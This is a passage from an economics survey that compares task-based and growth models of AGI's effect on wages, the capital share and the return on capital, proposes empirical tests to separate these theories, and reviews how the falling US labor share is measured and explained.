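Better machines lower the capital share by making automated tasks cheaper, while the spread of machines to new tasks raises it. In the middle row, these two effects roughly cancel out. If people keep a few percent of the tasks, machines eventually stop spreading to new tasks but keep improving, so the price of everything they make falls toward zero, as in the two-task example. Even if machines could do 95 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity, output would be only 3.6 times as high as before.

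The capital share can fall to zero without the return on capital falling to zero. In the simulation, the economy always invests 20 percent of its output, so owners would keep adding machines that earn next to nothing. Real owners would stop once the return fell too low. The capital share would still shrink toward zero because the machines would keep getting more productive, but owners would hold very little capital relative to national income, and each dollar of it could earn an ordinary return. The value of machines would shrink relative to the wage bill, so c/v would fall, the reverse of what Marx expected, even though machines did nearly all the work.

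Other economists find that the spread of automation is the stronger force. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by learning from data, and capital flows to the tasks that have little data so far. Machines are about to take over those tasks, so automation keeps spreading and the capital share rises, even though tasks are complements, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Current growth figures cannot show which of the three outcomes will occur. In the simulation based on private business, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. They separate sooner if all machines improve as fast as computers, but still only when few tasks are left to people.

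### How long the weak links last

According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, AI researchers and chief executives expect much faster growth than economists do mainly because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint. Yet the two camps could accept all of Jones and Tonetti's model and still disagree about growth, because the model's forecast depends on when machines take over the last weak links, after which growth explodes.

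Jones and Tonetti found that firms automated about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so the set of tasks left for people shrinks slowly. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia during the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that this trend comes from machines that each learned a single job. AI that can transfer learning between tasks could take over the remaining tasks together. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work around the end of the decade, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the fastest scenario of a later version of the model, which assumes an elasticity of only 0.2, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

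The data that Jones and Tonetti used end between 2017 and 2023, so they can neither refute nor confirm this forecast, which requires robots to advance much faster than most past automation. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but expects them to be things like energy instead of human labor. If so, most of the income from scarcity would go to whoever owns the energy, and wages would not rise as they do in the two-task example, where they rise because people do the scarce task.

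## Deriving the task-based prediction once machines can do every task

Weak links keep wages up because people do the scarce tasks. Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse once machines can do those tasks too, while Restrepo finds that workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AGI. The two task-based models differ less than these results suggest.

### Tasks ordered by complexity

Korinek and Suh break work down into very small tasks, such as reading the expression on a student's face. They rank tasks by complexity, which they measure by the computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises as computing power grows. New occupations only recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, reading a text and deciding whether to try again. Their model therefore lacks the new tasks that raise the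 labor share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account.

For tasks below the threshold, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and there are 10 units of capital per worker. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises while the capital stock stays the same.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
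|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.31 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.66 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.70 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9% |

At first automation raises the wage, because it puts plentiful capital to use and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. Once more than 70 percent of tasks are automated, the wage falls, because workers crowd into so few tasks that an additional hour of work adds less and less. At 91 percent (10/11), labor is no longer scarcer than capital, and the wage equals the return on one unit of capital, even though people still have tasks that no machine can do.

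The point where the premium disappears depends only on capital per worker. With one unit of capital per worker, the premium disappears when machines can do half of the tasks. The elasticity determines how steeply the wage falls. At an elasticity of 0.2 and 10 units of capital per worker, the wage drops by about 85 percent after machines reach 83 percent of tasks. Autor and Kausik estimate that wages in the twelve countries they studied are still on the rising side of the peak, but a large jump in automation could carry wages past it.

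### The race with capital accumulation

Capital grows because a higher return gives owners a reason to invest. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, an economy in which machines do everything produces output worth 50 percent of its capital stock each year. Subtracting 10 percent for depreciation and 4 percent for savers' impatience leaves 36 percent. Given how savers in the model behave, capital grows at half that rate, or 18 percent a year.

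Suppose the set of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year but never disappears. Wages then depend on how this percentage compares with the 18 percent.

| Yearly shrinkage of the tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | Settles above zero |
| 5% | 10% a year | Settles above zero |
| 15% | 6% a year | Falls to zero |
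| 20% | None, after a collapse | Falls to zero |

Wages grow fastest when the remaining tasks shrink by 9 percent a year. Above that rate investment cannot keep up, and above 18 percent wages collapse. At 15 percent, wages rise forever although the labor share vanishes, because output grows three times as fast as pay. (Korinek and Suh's 2024 text has the labor share going to one in this case, but their own growth rates imply zero.)

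Jones and Tonetti estimate that the remaining tasks have shrunk by about 2 percent a year in the past, far below the 18 percent a year beyond which wages would collapse. But that threshold depends on an assumption about how productive an economy run by machines would be. If its capital grew by only 5 percent a year, wages would collapse whenever the remaining tasks shrank by more than 5 percent a year.

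If there is a most complex task that people can do, machines can eventually do it too, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh consider such a limit plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. They simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. In the 20-year simulation, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year simulation, wages collapse after about three years. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50, a loss of 64 percent, and the return on capital before depreciation rises from 16 to 50 percent a year.

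In another simulation, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail that machines cannot do. Wages collapse here too, but they start to grow around the ninth year, once owners have built up enough capital to make labor scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes these scenarios, concludes that wages may decline even without full automation.

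A scarce natural resource makes workers worse off. If minerals or land earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even when the set of tasks left to people shrinks by only 1 percent a year. Within 25 years the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital. The scarce resource limits how much capital is worth owning, so capital accumulation eventually fails to keep up with automation, however slowly automation proceeds.

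The return on compute can also mislead during the transition, because very high returns may be temporary even on the way to full automation. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks and compute is scarce, each unit of compute replaces a well-paid worker and earns as much as that worker did. Owners then build more compute until it earns no more than other capital.

Society could also choose not to automate some jobs, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh calculated the pace of automation that maximizes wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, a government following this rule would start to hold automation back in year 14, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. Output would fall only slightly short of its potential at first, but eventually the economy would give up almost all the output it could have produced.

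### Output when compute can do everything

Restrepo starts from the amount of compute needed to replace a person in each kind of work. Under AGI this amount is finite for all work, including physical and social work. He argues that enough compute would make up for any human touch that a machine therapist lacks, so therapy can be automated but takes a lot of compute. He also assumes that compute grows without limit.

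He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, is essential for growth, so its price rises without limit if its quantity stops growing while the economy expands. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts or perhaps academic economics, can stay at a fixed quantity without becoming ever more expensive.

Restrepo proves that machines will eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. Output can grow without limit, since the economy could always spread its compute over every kind of work. The number of people is fixed, so if they alone did some bottleneck task, its price would rise without limit while the value of compute in other uses would not. Moving compute into that task would therefore eventually become profitable.

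From then on, a person who does a job that would otherwise take four units of compute frees those four units for something else. The person is worth as much as four units of compute. The economy behaves as if it had one pooled resource, and with constant returns to scale

output = A × (compute + compute that workers replace),

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. (Supplementary work left entirely to people adds a separate term, which does not grow with compute.) Each worker does the job in which they replace the most compute and earns A times that amount. People in supplementary work that machines do not do earn less than the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise firms would use the compute.

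The effect appears in a hypothetical economy with one worker and two bottleneck tasks, paperwork and nursing. Output is √(paperwork × nursing). Replacing the worker takes one unit of compute in paperwork and four in nursing.

| Stage | Compute | Output | Wage | Price of a unit of compute | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 100% |
| Machines can do paperwork | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 50% |
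| Machines can do both | 100 | 26 | 1 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Later | 1,000 | 251 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4% |

When machines can do only paperwork, more compute raises the nurse's wage. Doubling compute to 200 would raise it from 5 to 7.1. Once machines can do both tasks, more compute raises output in proportion but doesn't affect the wage, which stays equal to the value of four units of compute.

This stagnation occurs only if there is no other technical progress. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AGI does scientific research, which raises A. His equations imply that wages then grow as fast as A. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and A grew a third as fast (an illustrative figure), wages would grow by about 7 percent a year and output by about 27 percent. The labor share would still go to zero.

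Restrepo's model does not predict the return on capital. It includes the rent on a unit of compute but not the cost of building one, because it takes the growth of compute as given.

### How much compute it would take

In Restrepo's long run, the labor share cannot exceed the compute needed to replace all workers divided by the sum of that amount and installed compute. He estimates that one worker is equivalent to between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second and that the world's installed capacity is 10^21. Five billion workers would then be equivalent to between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^27 operations per second. Installed compute would have to grow by a factor of 5,000 to 5 million to match them, and the ceiling on the labor share would then be 50 percent.

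Compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. At that pace, the ceiling would reach 50 percent in 33 to 60 years, or in 12 to 22 years if compute doubled every year. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, which would leave labor with practically nothing.

These dates are not forecasts, because the calculation leaves out a great deal:

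- The ceiling applies only after machines have taken on all bottleneck work. On current figures it is above 99.9 percent, which tells us nothing about today's labor share.
- The range is based on estimates of what a brain does, but an employer cares about what a machine needs to do the same job. According to Korinek and Suh, a computer can do a sum in one operation for which the brain may need the equivalent of billions. Physical tasks can be far more demanding for machines.
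- Computers can run all week, while a full-time employee works about a quarter of it. Counting this cuts the required growth to a factor of roughly 1,200 to 1.2 million.
- Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to replace a worker, which lowers the ceiling without any new chips.
- Owners of buildings, robots and land also take a share of income, so the labor share can be well below the ceiling.

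### Why one model has wages rising and the other has them collapsing

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before by imagining a no-AGI zone. Suppose that 1 percent of workers moved there and produced as people did before AGI. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1 percent of the old output. Competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so this move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore have earned at least as much in the AGI economy as they would produce in the zone.

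The proof works because the zone needs only workers. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, so workers receive the whole output. In the last table, this is the row without machines, where the wage is 0.5. The wage after AGI is indeed higher, at 1, but it is 80 percent lower than the 5 that the worker earned when machines could do only paperwork.

The same holds in Korinek and Suh's model. In the first table of this section, the wage is 1.00 both when machines can do nothing and when they can do everything. The "collapse" Korinek and Suh describe is a fall from the high wages of a partly automated economy, so it doesn't contradict Restrepo's theorem.

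Workers today are in a partly automated economy, so they care about the comparison that Korinek and Suh make. A no-AGI zone would not protect their current wages. To produce as before, the worker in the example would need 100 units of compute, which used to cost 5 and now cost 25, more than the zone's output of 10. Workers are sure to keep their old wage only if compute and the other equipment they use do not become more expensive.

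Whether the wage falls depends on what limits automation. If machines in the example could do nursing from the beginning, hospitals would start to use them once the economy had four units of compute. The wage would rise from 0.5 to 1 by then and stay there, so it would never reach 5 and then fall. Restrepo finds more generally that when compute is the constraint, its price falls steadily and total wages rise throughout, although some workers' pay dips for a while.

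If algorithms are the constraint on automation, compute is already plentiful when a new capability arrives, so firms adopt the capability at once. Workers in the last tasks to be automated earn a large premium and then lose it suddenly. Korinek and Suh's model is a case of this kind because its automation threshold moves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much capital there is.

Their assumption that one unit of capital replaces one worker in every task also makes the wage fall further. In Restrepo's model, people can move into the work that takes the most compute. If nursing in the example took 100 units of compute instead of four, hospitals would save nothing by switching to machines, and the wage would stay at 5.

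Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* covers a shorter period, up to 2030, and finds a milder version of this divergence. Even in its most extreme scenario, where GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, people move out of cognitive occupations. Wages in those occupations grow more slowly than they would without AI, while wages elsewhere grow faster.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. By analogy, people would specialize in the work where machines' lead is smallest, and machines would do the rest.

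Restrepo accepts that people specialize, but not that machines leave that work to them. In the example, the worker does nursing, which replaces four units of compute instead of one, so comparative advantage quadruples the wage from 0.25 to 1. But if machines left all nursing to the worker when there were 1,000 units of compute, the economy would have plenty of paperwork and hardly any nursing, and output would be 32 instead of 251. A trading partner that is much larger than the other produces both goods, and its costs set their relative price. The small partner benefits from trade at that price but cannot raise it.

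Comparative advantage therefore explains why people still have something worth selling, but it doesn't stop their share of income from falling to zero. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that the principle implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or the distribution of gains. Albrecht describes perfect substitution between capital and labor as a world in which people have no comparative advantage in any task. In Restrepo's model, people do have a comparative advantage, yet compute and labor become perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole, and the labor share goes to zero as compute grows.

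### Objections to Restrepo

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter for a conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace people in every kind of work, since sport, for example, is valuable because people do it. They do not think this damages the theory much, because unlimited growth only requires machines to do enough of the work, not all of it.

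Their objection to constant returns to scale is more serious. If rare earth minerals or energy are scarce, doubling compute and labor will not double output, and Restrepo's conclusions hold only if AI can also replace those inputs. The assumption also covers consumers' tastes. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on services such as health care, entertainment and education. If they want people to provide these services, the labor share could fall much more slowly than in Restrepo's model, or stop falling.

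Thompson and his co-authors also doubt that workers would gain from a transition that starts with today's partial automation. They cite David Autor and Thompson's finding that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their marginal product, which Restrepo rules out by assuming competitive markets.

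In the July draft of *We Wont be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) had already conceded that his argument about wages breaks down if people and AGI compete for a finite resource. In the October chapter, where he thanks the three discussants, he adds that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that the combined income from labor, land and other scarce resources would rise even if their supply did not expand. This offers little reassurance to someone who owns no land, because the combined income can rise while wages fall. The October version still begins from an economy without compute, so it does not answer the objection about today's workers.

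The discussants' remaining objection is to Restrepo's assumption that compute will keep growing. They point out that what a dollar buys in microprocessors improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. If AI remains more expensive than people for many tasks, firms may have no reason to build much more compute. Its growth could then stop, and the labor share would stop falling too. They cite Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated that employing people for tasks computer vision could already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

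The microprocessor figures predate the boom in AI chips, which Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate have become cheaper much faster. Still, in a model that includes the cost of building compute, the labor share could stop falling well above zero.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that the bottleneck is checking what machines produce. If firms use AI agents without enough human oversight, some of the output only looks useful and reduces the capital stock. In Restrepo's terms, checking would be bottleneck work that no amount of compute can do reliably. Machines then could not do every task, and people who check their work would earn high wages because checking would be the weak link in production. Restrepo's definition of AGI assumes that machines can check output reliably, but whether they can is an empirical question.

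## Choosing observations that separate the theories

The table below compares the predictions. Each entry is the effect of automation relative to what would have happened without it, since other technical progress can raise wages in any row. The last row covers growing market power, which is not a theory of automation but can produce some of the same figures.

| Case | Wage | Labor share | Return on capital | Pure profit |
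|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx, workers present | Low, because of unemployment | Falls | Falls in the long run | Not separated from the return |
| Strict Marxian limit, no workers | No wage | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Physical-surplus limit, no workers | No wage | Zero | Positive if machines make more than they use up | None |
| Neoclassical, elasticity below 1 | Rises | Rises | Falls | None |
| Neoclassical, robots as perfect substitutes | Falls when robots arrive, then flat | Toward zero | Rises and stays high | None |
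| Task-based, slow capital growth | Falls or stagnates | Falls | Rises | None |
| Task-based, fast capital growth | Rises | Falls | Rises, then returns to its old level | None |
| Feasible full automation | Settles at the value of the compute a worker replaces | Toward zero | Rises in Korinek and Suh's model; Restrepo makes no prediction | None, unless land or energy is scarce |
| Growing market power, no automation | Lags behind output | Falls | Ordinary return does not rise | Rises |

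Most of the entries under pure profit say "none" because the models assume competition, so that column mainly serves to detect market power.

### Why the labor share says so little

The labor share falls, or is already zero, in every row except the one with an elasticity below 1. A lasting rise would therefore be evidence of an elasticity below 1 or of the permanent weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. A fall would be less informative because it is compatible with nearly all the other cases.

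Suppose a competitive economy produces 100 with a capital stock of 300. Workers receive 55 and owners 45, so capital earns 15 percent a year before depreciation. The next table shows five ways the labor share could fall to 50 percent with the same number of workers.

| Cause | Capital | Output | Real wage | Owners' income per unit of capital | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitution (elasticity of 2) | +49% | +21% | +10% | −10% | 0 |
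| Machines take over 5 tasks in 100, capital fixed | 0 | +0.5% | −9% | +12% | 0 |
| The same, after capital has grown | +25% | +12% | +2% | 0 | 0 |
| Firms gain market power and add a 10 percent mark-up | 0 | 0 | −9% | +11% | 9 |
| Marx's case: more machines, same real wage | +33% | +10% | 0 | −8% | Not separated |

The two rows on tasks use the task-based model from the earlier worked example and assume that machines initially cost 18 percent less than the workers they replace. A five-point fall in the labor share does not by itself show which of these causes was responsible. Depending on the cause, the wage might have risen by a tenth or fallen by almost as much.

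### Patterns that do separate the theories

A falling labor share together with a falling wage and a rising return on capital is much more informative, because adding more of the same machines can't produce that combination. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, adding AI capital always lowers its return, even when the elasticity is high enough for wages to fall too. Something else must have changed, such as what machines can do or how much power firms have over prices.

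Displacement and market power look almost identical in the table until one separates out pure profit. When machines take over tasks, an additional machine earns 12 percent more, so owners have a reason to build more. When firms add a mark-up, an additional machine earns 9 percent less, and the extra income comes from restricting competition. Investment should therefore speed up under displacement and slow down under market power. Checking investment is useful because estimates of pure profit are uncertain.

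In Marx's case, wages stagnate while the return on capital falls, a combination the other theories rule out. In the example, owners earn 13.75 percent on a capital stock of 400. At that return, a firm that kept the old technique would pay 55 in wages and about 41 for the use of its capital, so it would make 100 of output for about 96. No firm would switch to the new technique, which costs as much as it produces. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, credits the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon with showing that, in neoclassical models generally, the rate of profit cannot fall while workers also get poorer. Okishio's theorem excludes nearly the same combination without using marginal products.

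If real wages stagnated for decades while the return on capital fell, and neither pure profit nor income from land rose, the evidence would favor Marx's theory over its rivals. Economists would have to measure the return at current prices rather than at the prices firms originally paid, as Kliman does. They should also exclude slumps, when idle machines can depress wages and returns together. Capital goods must not have become more expensive or begun to wear out faster, since either would lower the return for reasons unrelated to labor.

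Economists can use the direction of a change even when its size is uncertain. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) classifies the current AI economy by the sign of a number. This number combines the effect of slightly more automation on demand, through households' wages and capital income, with a term for the wage bill of exposed workers. A positive sign means that productivity gains outweigh the losses, and a negative sign means the reverse. But the analyst chooses how much weight the exposed workers get, and a different weight can reverse the sign.

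### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, set the best-known precedent for this kind of test. He asked whether information technology was about to push the economy into a "singularity", which he measured as growth above 20 percent a year.

His model has a constant number of workers and a constant saving rate. Technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years. The capital share approaches 100 percent, but wages also grow ever faster, by 200 percent a year in year 80.

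From this model he derived six signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) took up three of the six and explained why it dropped the others.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | His verdict | Stanford's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1 overall | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
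| Faster productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | Kept |
| Rising capital share | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 85 years away | Kept |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative | Dropped: direction unclear |
| Rising share of information capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away | Kept |
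| Productivity growth that official data miss | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative | Dropped for now: no regular data |

Two of the six tests came out weakly positive, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

His dates are much less secure than his verdicts. He extended a straight line to predict that the capital share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. In his model, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income grows a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If effective capital per worker grows 13 percent a year, the capital share takes about 70 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent. At 30 percent a year, it takes 30. Effective capital grows faster over time in the model because owners reinvest a growing output, so if the model is right, a straight line gives too late a date. The rise he measured, half a percentage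 point a year, is also about what the model would produce in its early decades. His data are therefore evidence against an explosion that had already begun, but they cannot show whether one is approaching slowly or not at all.

The test based on capital and output has a different problem. Nordhaus scored the slow fall in capital relative to output as a failure, but it could equally well be a pass. Stanford Digital Economy Lab argues that capital would fall relative to output in an automated economy because each unit of capital would produce more and more. Nordhaus's equation for the limit implies the same, with output per unit of capital growing by 10 percent a year, unless a better machine counts as more capital.

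The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a tracker of 12 indicators in June 2026. By July 1, the lab had rated two of them as strong evidence of a transformation: the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets. It rated four as mild evidence and six, including growth in output and productivity, as neutral. It saw no decisive evidence overall.

To rate each indicator, the lab fits a trend to the series up to 2019, takes the trend's value in 2010, and simulates how far the series would normally stray from that level. It counts a recent value above 80 percent of the simulations as mild evidence and one above 95 percent as strong. If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 indicators would still reach "mild" by chance. More importantly, a series that was already climbing before 2010 can be rated "strong" just because it kept climbing, as the capital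 share did. The rating shows that the capital share is high, but not which of the causes in the earlier table raised it.

One of the lab's additions bears more directly on full automation. It measures how much of a dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines made machines without any human help, this share would reach 100 percent. In electronics, it has been flat or slightly falling.

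### How such a test goes wrong

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until machines can do most tasks and only then collapse, so rising wages today do not refute their forecast. Mandel claims that profit would disappear in an economy without any workers, so no present-day rate of return can contradict him. Even a profitable supply chain that ran entirely without people would not refute the claim as long as people worked elsewhere. For now, economists can test it only by examining its logic, as Steedman did.

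Marx's law of the falling rate of profit lets counter-tendencies excuse any result, but a defender could fix this by committing to numbers. In the hypothetical accounts from the beginning, c/v is 5.5, s/v is 55 percent and the rate of profit is 8.5 percent. If mechanization raises c/v to 8, the rate falls only if s/v stays below 76 percent, so workers must keep more than 57 percent of net output, compared with 65 percent before mechanization. A steeper drop in the labor share would count against Marx's forecast, although people often cite a falling labor share in its support.

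Task-based theorists can make excuses too, attributing falling wages to slow capital growth, rising wages to fast capital growth and a stable labor share to new tasks. Here again the remedy is to measure capital growth and new tasks. In the example where machines take over five tasks in 100, capital has to grow by 20 percent to return the wage to its starting level. If capital had grown by only 10 percent, the model would predict a wage 4 percent lower, and a rise would be evidence against it unless something else had raised productivity.

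A high return on scarce AI hardware can be mistaken for a rise in the general return on capital. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that prices have climbed for direct inputs to data centers, such as memory chips. Owners of such equipment may earn the temporarily high returns that Korinek and Suh expect on compute. But if all capital earns 10 percent, AI hardware makes up 10 of a capital stock of 300, and a shortage raises the hardware's return to 40 percent, the return on all capital rises only to 11 percent. If the market price of the hardware then quadruples, its income of 4 is again 10 percent of its value, so the measured return falls even though nobody earns less. A test of automation's effect on the return on capital therefore has to cover the whole economy and use the same valuation throughout.

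Expectations of AI can be mistaken for its effects. Carollo and colleagues attribute the investment boom to expected as well as current demand for AI services, and find only small effects on employment and productivity so far. Building a data center raises spending and chipmakers' profits before its machines replace any workers. Interest rates are especially hard to interpret because expectations of rapid growth alone could raise them, which is partly why researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab include them. Between the lab's June and July ratings, the real interest rate moved from neutral to mild evidence.

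Ordinary business cycles can mislead in the same way. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that labor input through 2025 grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew at nearly its earlier pace. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would firms shedding surplus staff after a downturn. Capital input also grew more slowly, whereas firms replacing people with machines on a large scale would have needed more of it.

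## Testing against the labor share

American workers received 66.2 percent of nonfarm business income at the end of 1960 and 53.7 percent at the start of 2026, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (summarized in EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Until then, economists sometimes treated the share as a constant in long-run models (Conversable Economist, *Behind declining labor share of income*, 2018).

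The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the labor share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8 percent, the lowest since its series began in 1947. In September, a yearly revision of the national accounts raised the estimate of workers' pay. *Productivity and Costs* (2026) now gives the record low as 53.0 percent, in the third quarter, so the second-quarter figure must now be higher. The cost and price indexes in the same release imply that it is about 53.4 percent. The revision was larger than the fall from the second quarter to the third, so a single quarter's record means little.

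### What the measurement choices do to the trend

Other measures are also at record lows. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. This measure leaves out the self-employed, who were a much larger part of the workforce in 1929. Their exclusion held the figure down then, so comparing the two years understates how far labor's share has fallen.

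The Bureau includes the self-employed, but its assumption about their hourly pay gave them too much labor income in the 1980s, which makes the later fall in the series look too steep. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the published decline to this procedure. Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* mentions another possible distortion. Many American businesses pass their profits straight to their owners, who pay personal income tax on them. If a doctor who owns such a practice takes profit instead of a salary, part of her pay is counted as capital income even though her work hasn't changed.

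Depreciation matters because firms have shifted toward equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. If the labor share of gross output falls from 58 to 55 percent while depreciation rises from 10 to 15 percent of output, the labor share of net output stays between 64 and 65 percent. AI hardware could widen the gap between the gross and net shares. Suppose an economy with a 55 percent gross labor share and 15 percent depreciation adds AI hardware worth 5 for every 100 of output, and the hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year. Replacing the lost value takes 1.5 a year, so the gross labor share falls to 54 percent even if workers keep the same share of net output.

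Measures of the labor share for the whole economy include the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, all of which is capital income. The Bureau's headline series leaves out owner-occupied homes, along with government and nonprofit institutions, and covers about three quarters of GDP. Rising home values therefore cannot explain its fall from 66 to 53 percent.

The treatment of software and research has the largest effect. American statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised the older figures to match. Suppose a firm adds 100 of value and pays 60 in wages, of which 5 goes to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. If the software counts as a running cost, the labor share is 60 percent. If it counts as investment, the firm has also produced an asset worth 5, so the labor share is 60/105, or 57.1 percent. If 10 of the 60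 goes to programmers, the share drops to 54.5 percent, although workers' pay and the firm's sales have not changed. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this treatment explains the entire decline in the American labor share.

The new treatment is reasonable, since software earns income for years, as a machine does. But part of the decline then reflects a growing stock of software and research rather than machines taking over work. These corrections overlap, so their effects cannot be added together. A substantial fall remains after correcting for the self-employed, but little or none remains after treating software and research as running costs.

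### Four explanations that add up to too much

Economists who accept the decline as real disagree about its cause. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that, across countries, the labor share fell more where the price of capital goods fell faster. They concluded that cheaper capital goods, which many economists credit to information technology, explain about half of the worldwide decline. Their explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, and they estimated 1.25. Most other estimates are well below 1, and Gechert and colleagues settled on 0.3. If the lower figures are right, cheaper capital goods should have raised the labor share.

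Task-based models avoid this problem because machines can take over tasks, and so lower the labor share, whatever the elasticity. But the evidence for them is partly circular. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the speed of displacement largely from movements in industries' labor shares that prices could not explain, and Moll and colleagues chose the amount of automation that reproduces the observed fall. Both studies show that automation could account for the decline, but they are not independent evidence that it did.

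Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin tested the globalization explanation by comparing American industries. They found that employees' share of income fell more where import competition grew most. Extended to the whole economy, this pattern would explain 3.3 points of the 3.9-percentage-point fall in that share over 25 years. Yet Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the labor share also fell in China, India and Mexico, which received much of the work that rich countries sent abroad. The two findings are compatible only if the jobs that moved were labor-intensive by American standards but capital-intensive by Mexican or Chinese ones.

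Weaker bargaining power is another common explanation, and GDN Online lists the decline of organized labor alongside globalization and automation. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, measured how much more workers earn in unions, large firms and high-paying industries than similar workers elsewhere. They estimated that this extra pay fell from 12 to 6 percent of the net output of nonfinancial companies between the early 1980s and the 2010s, enough to account for most of the fall in the labor share. But the labor share also fell in Scandinavia, where unions remained strong.

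In support of the market power explanation, Barkai found that capital costs and wages both fell as shares of output, leaving a growing share for pure profit. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, showed that the typical American firm's labor share barely changed, while sales moved to large companies that pay a small part of their income as wages. This could mean that the large companies have gained power over prices, or that they are more efficient and more automated than their competitors.

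Taken at face value, these estimates add up to several times the actual decline. Each study tests its favored cause with little allowance for the others, so different studies attribute the same fall to different causes that moved together after 1980. Karabarbounis and Neiman found the decline in seven of the eight largest economies, which makes a cause that operates in many countries more likely. That favors technology over American labor law, but measurement could also explain the decline, since most countries follow the same international rules for counting software and research.

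### How much of the fall predates AI

The labor share was about 54.6 percent in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. (This figure and those in the table come from chaining the Bureau's indexes back from 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026.) About seven eighths of the fall since 1960 had happened by 2023, or more than three quarters if the fall is measured from 60 percent, the bottom of the postwar range.

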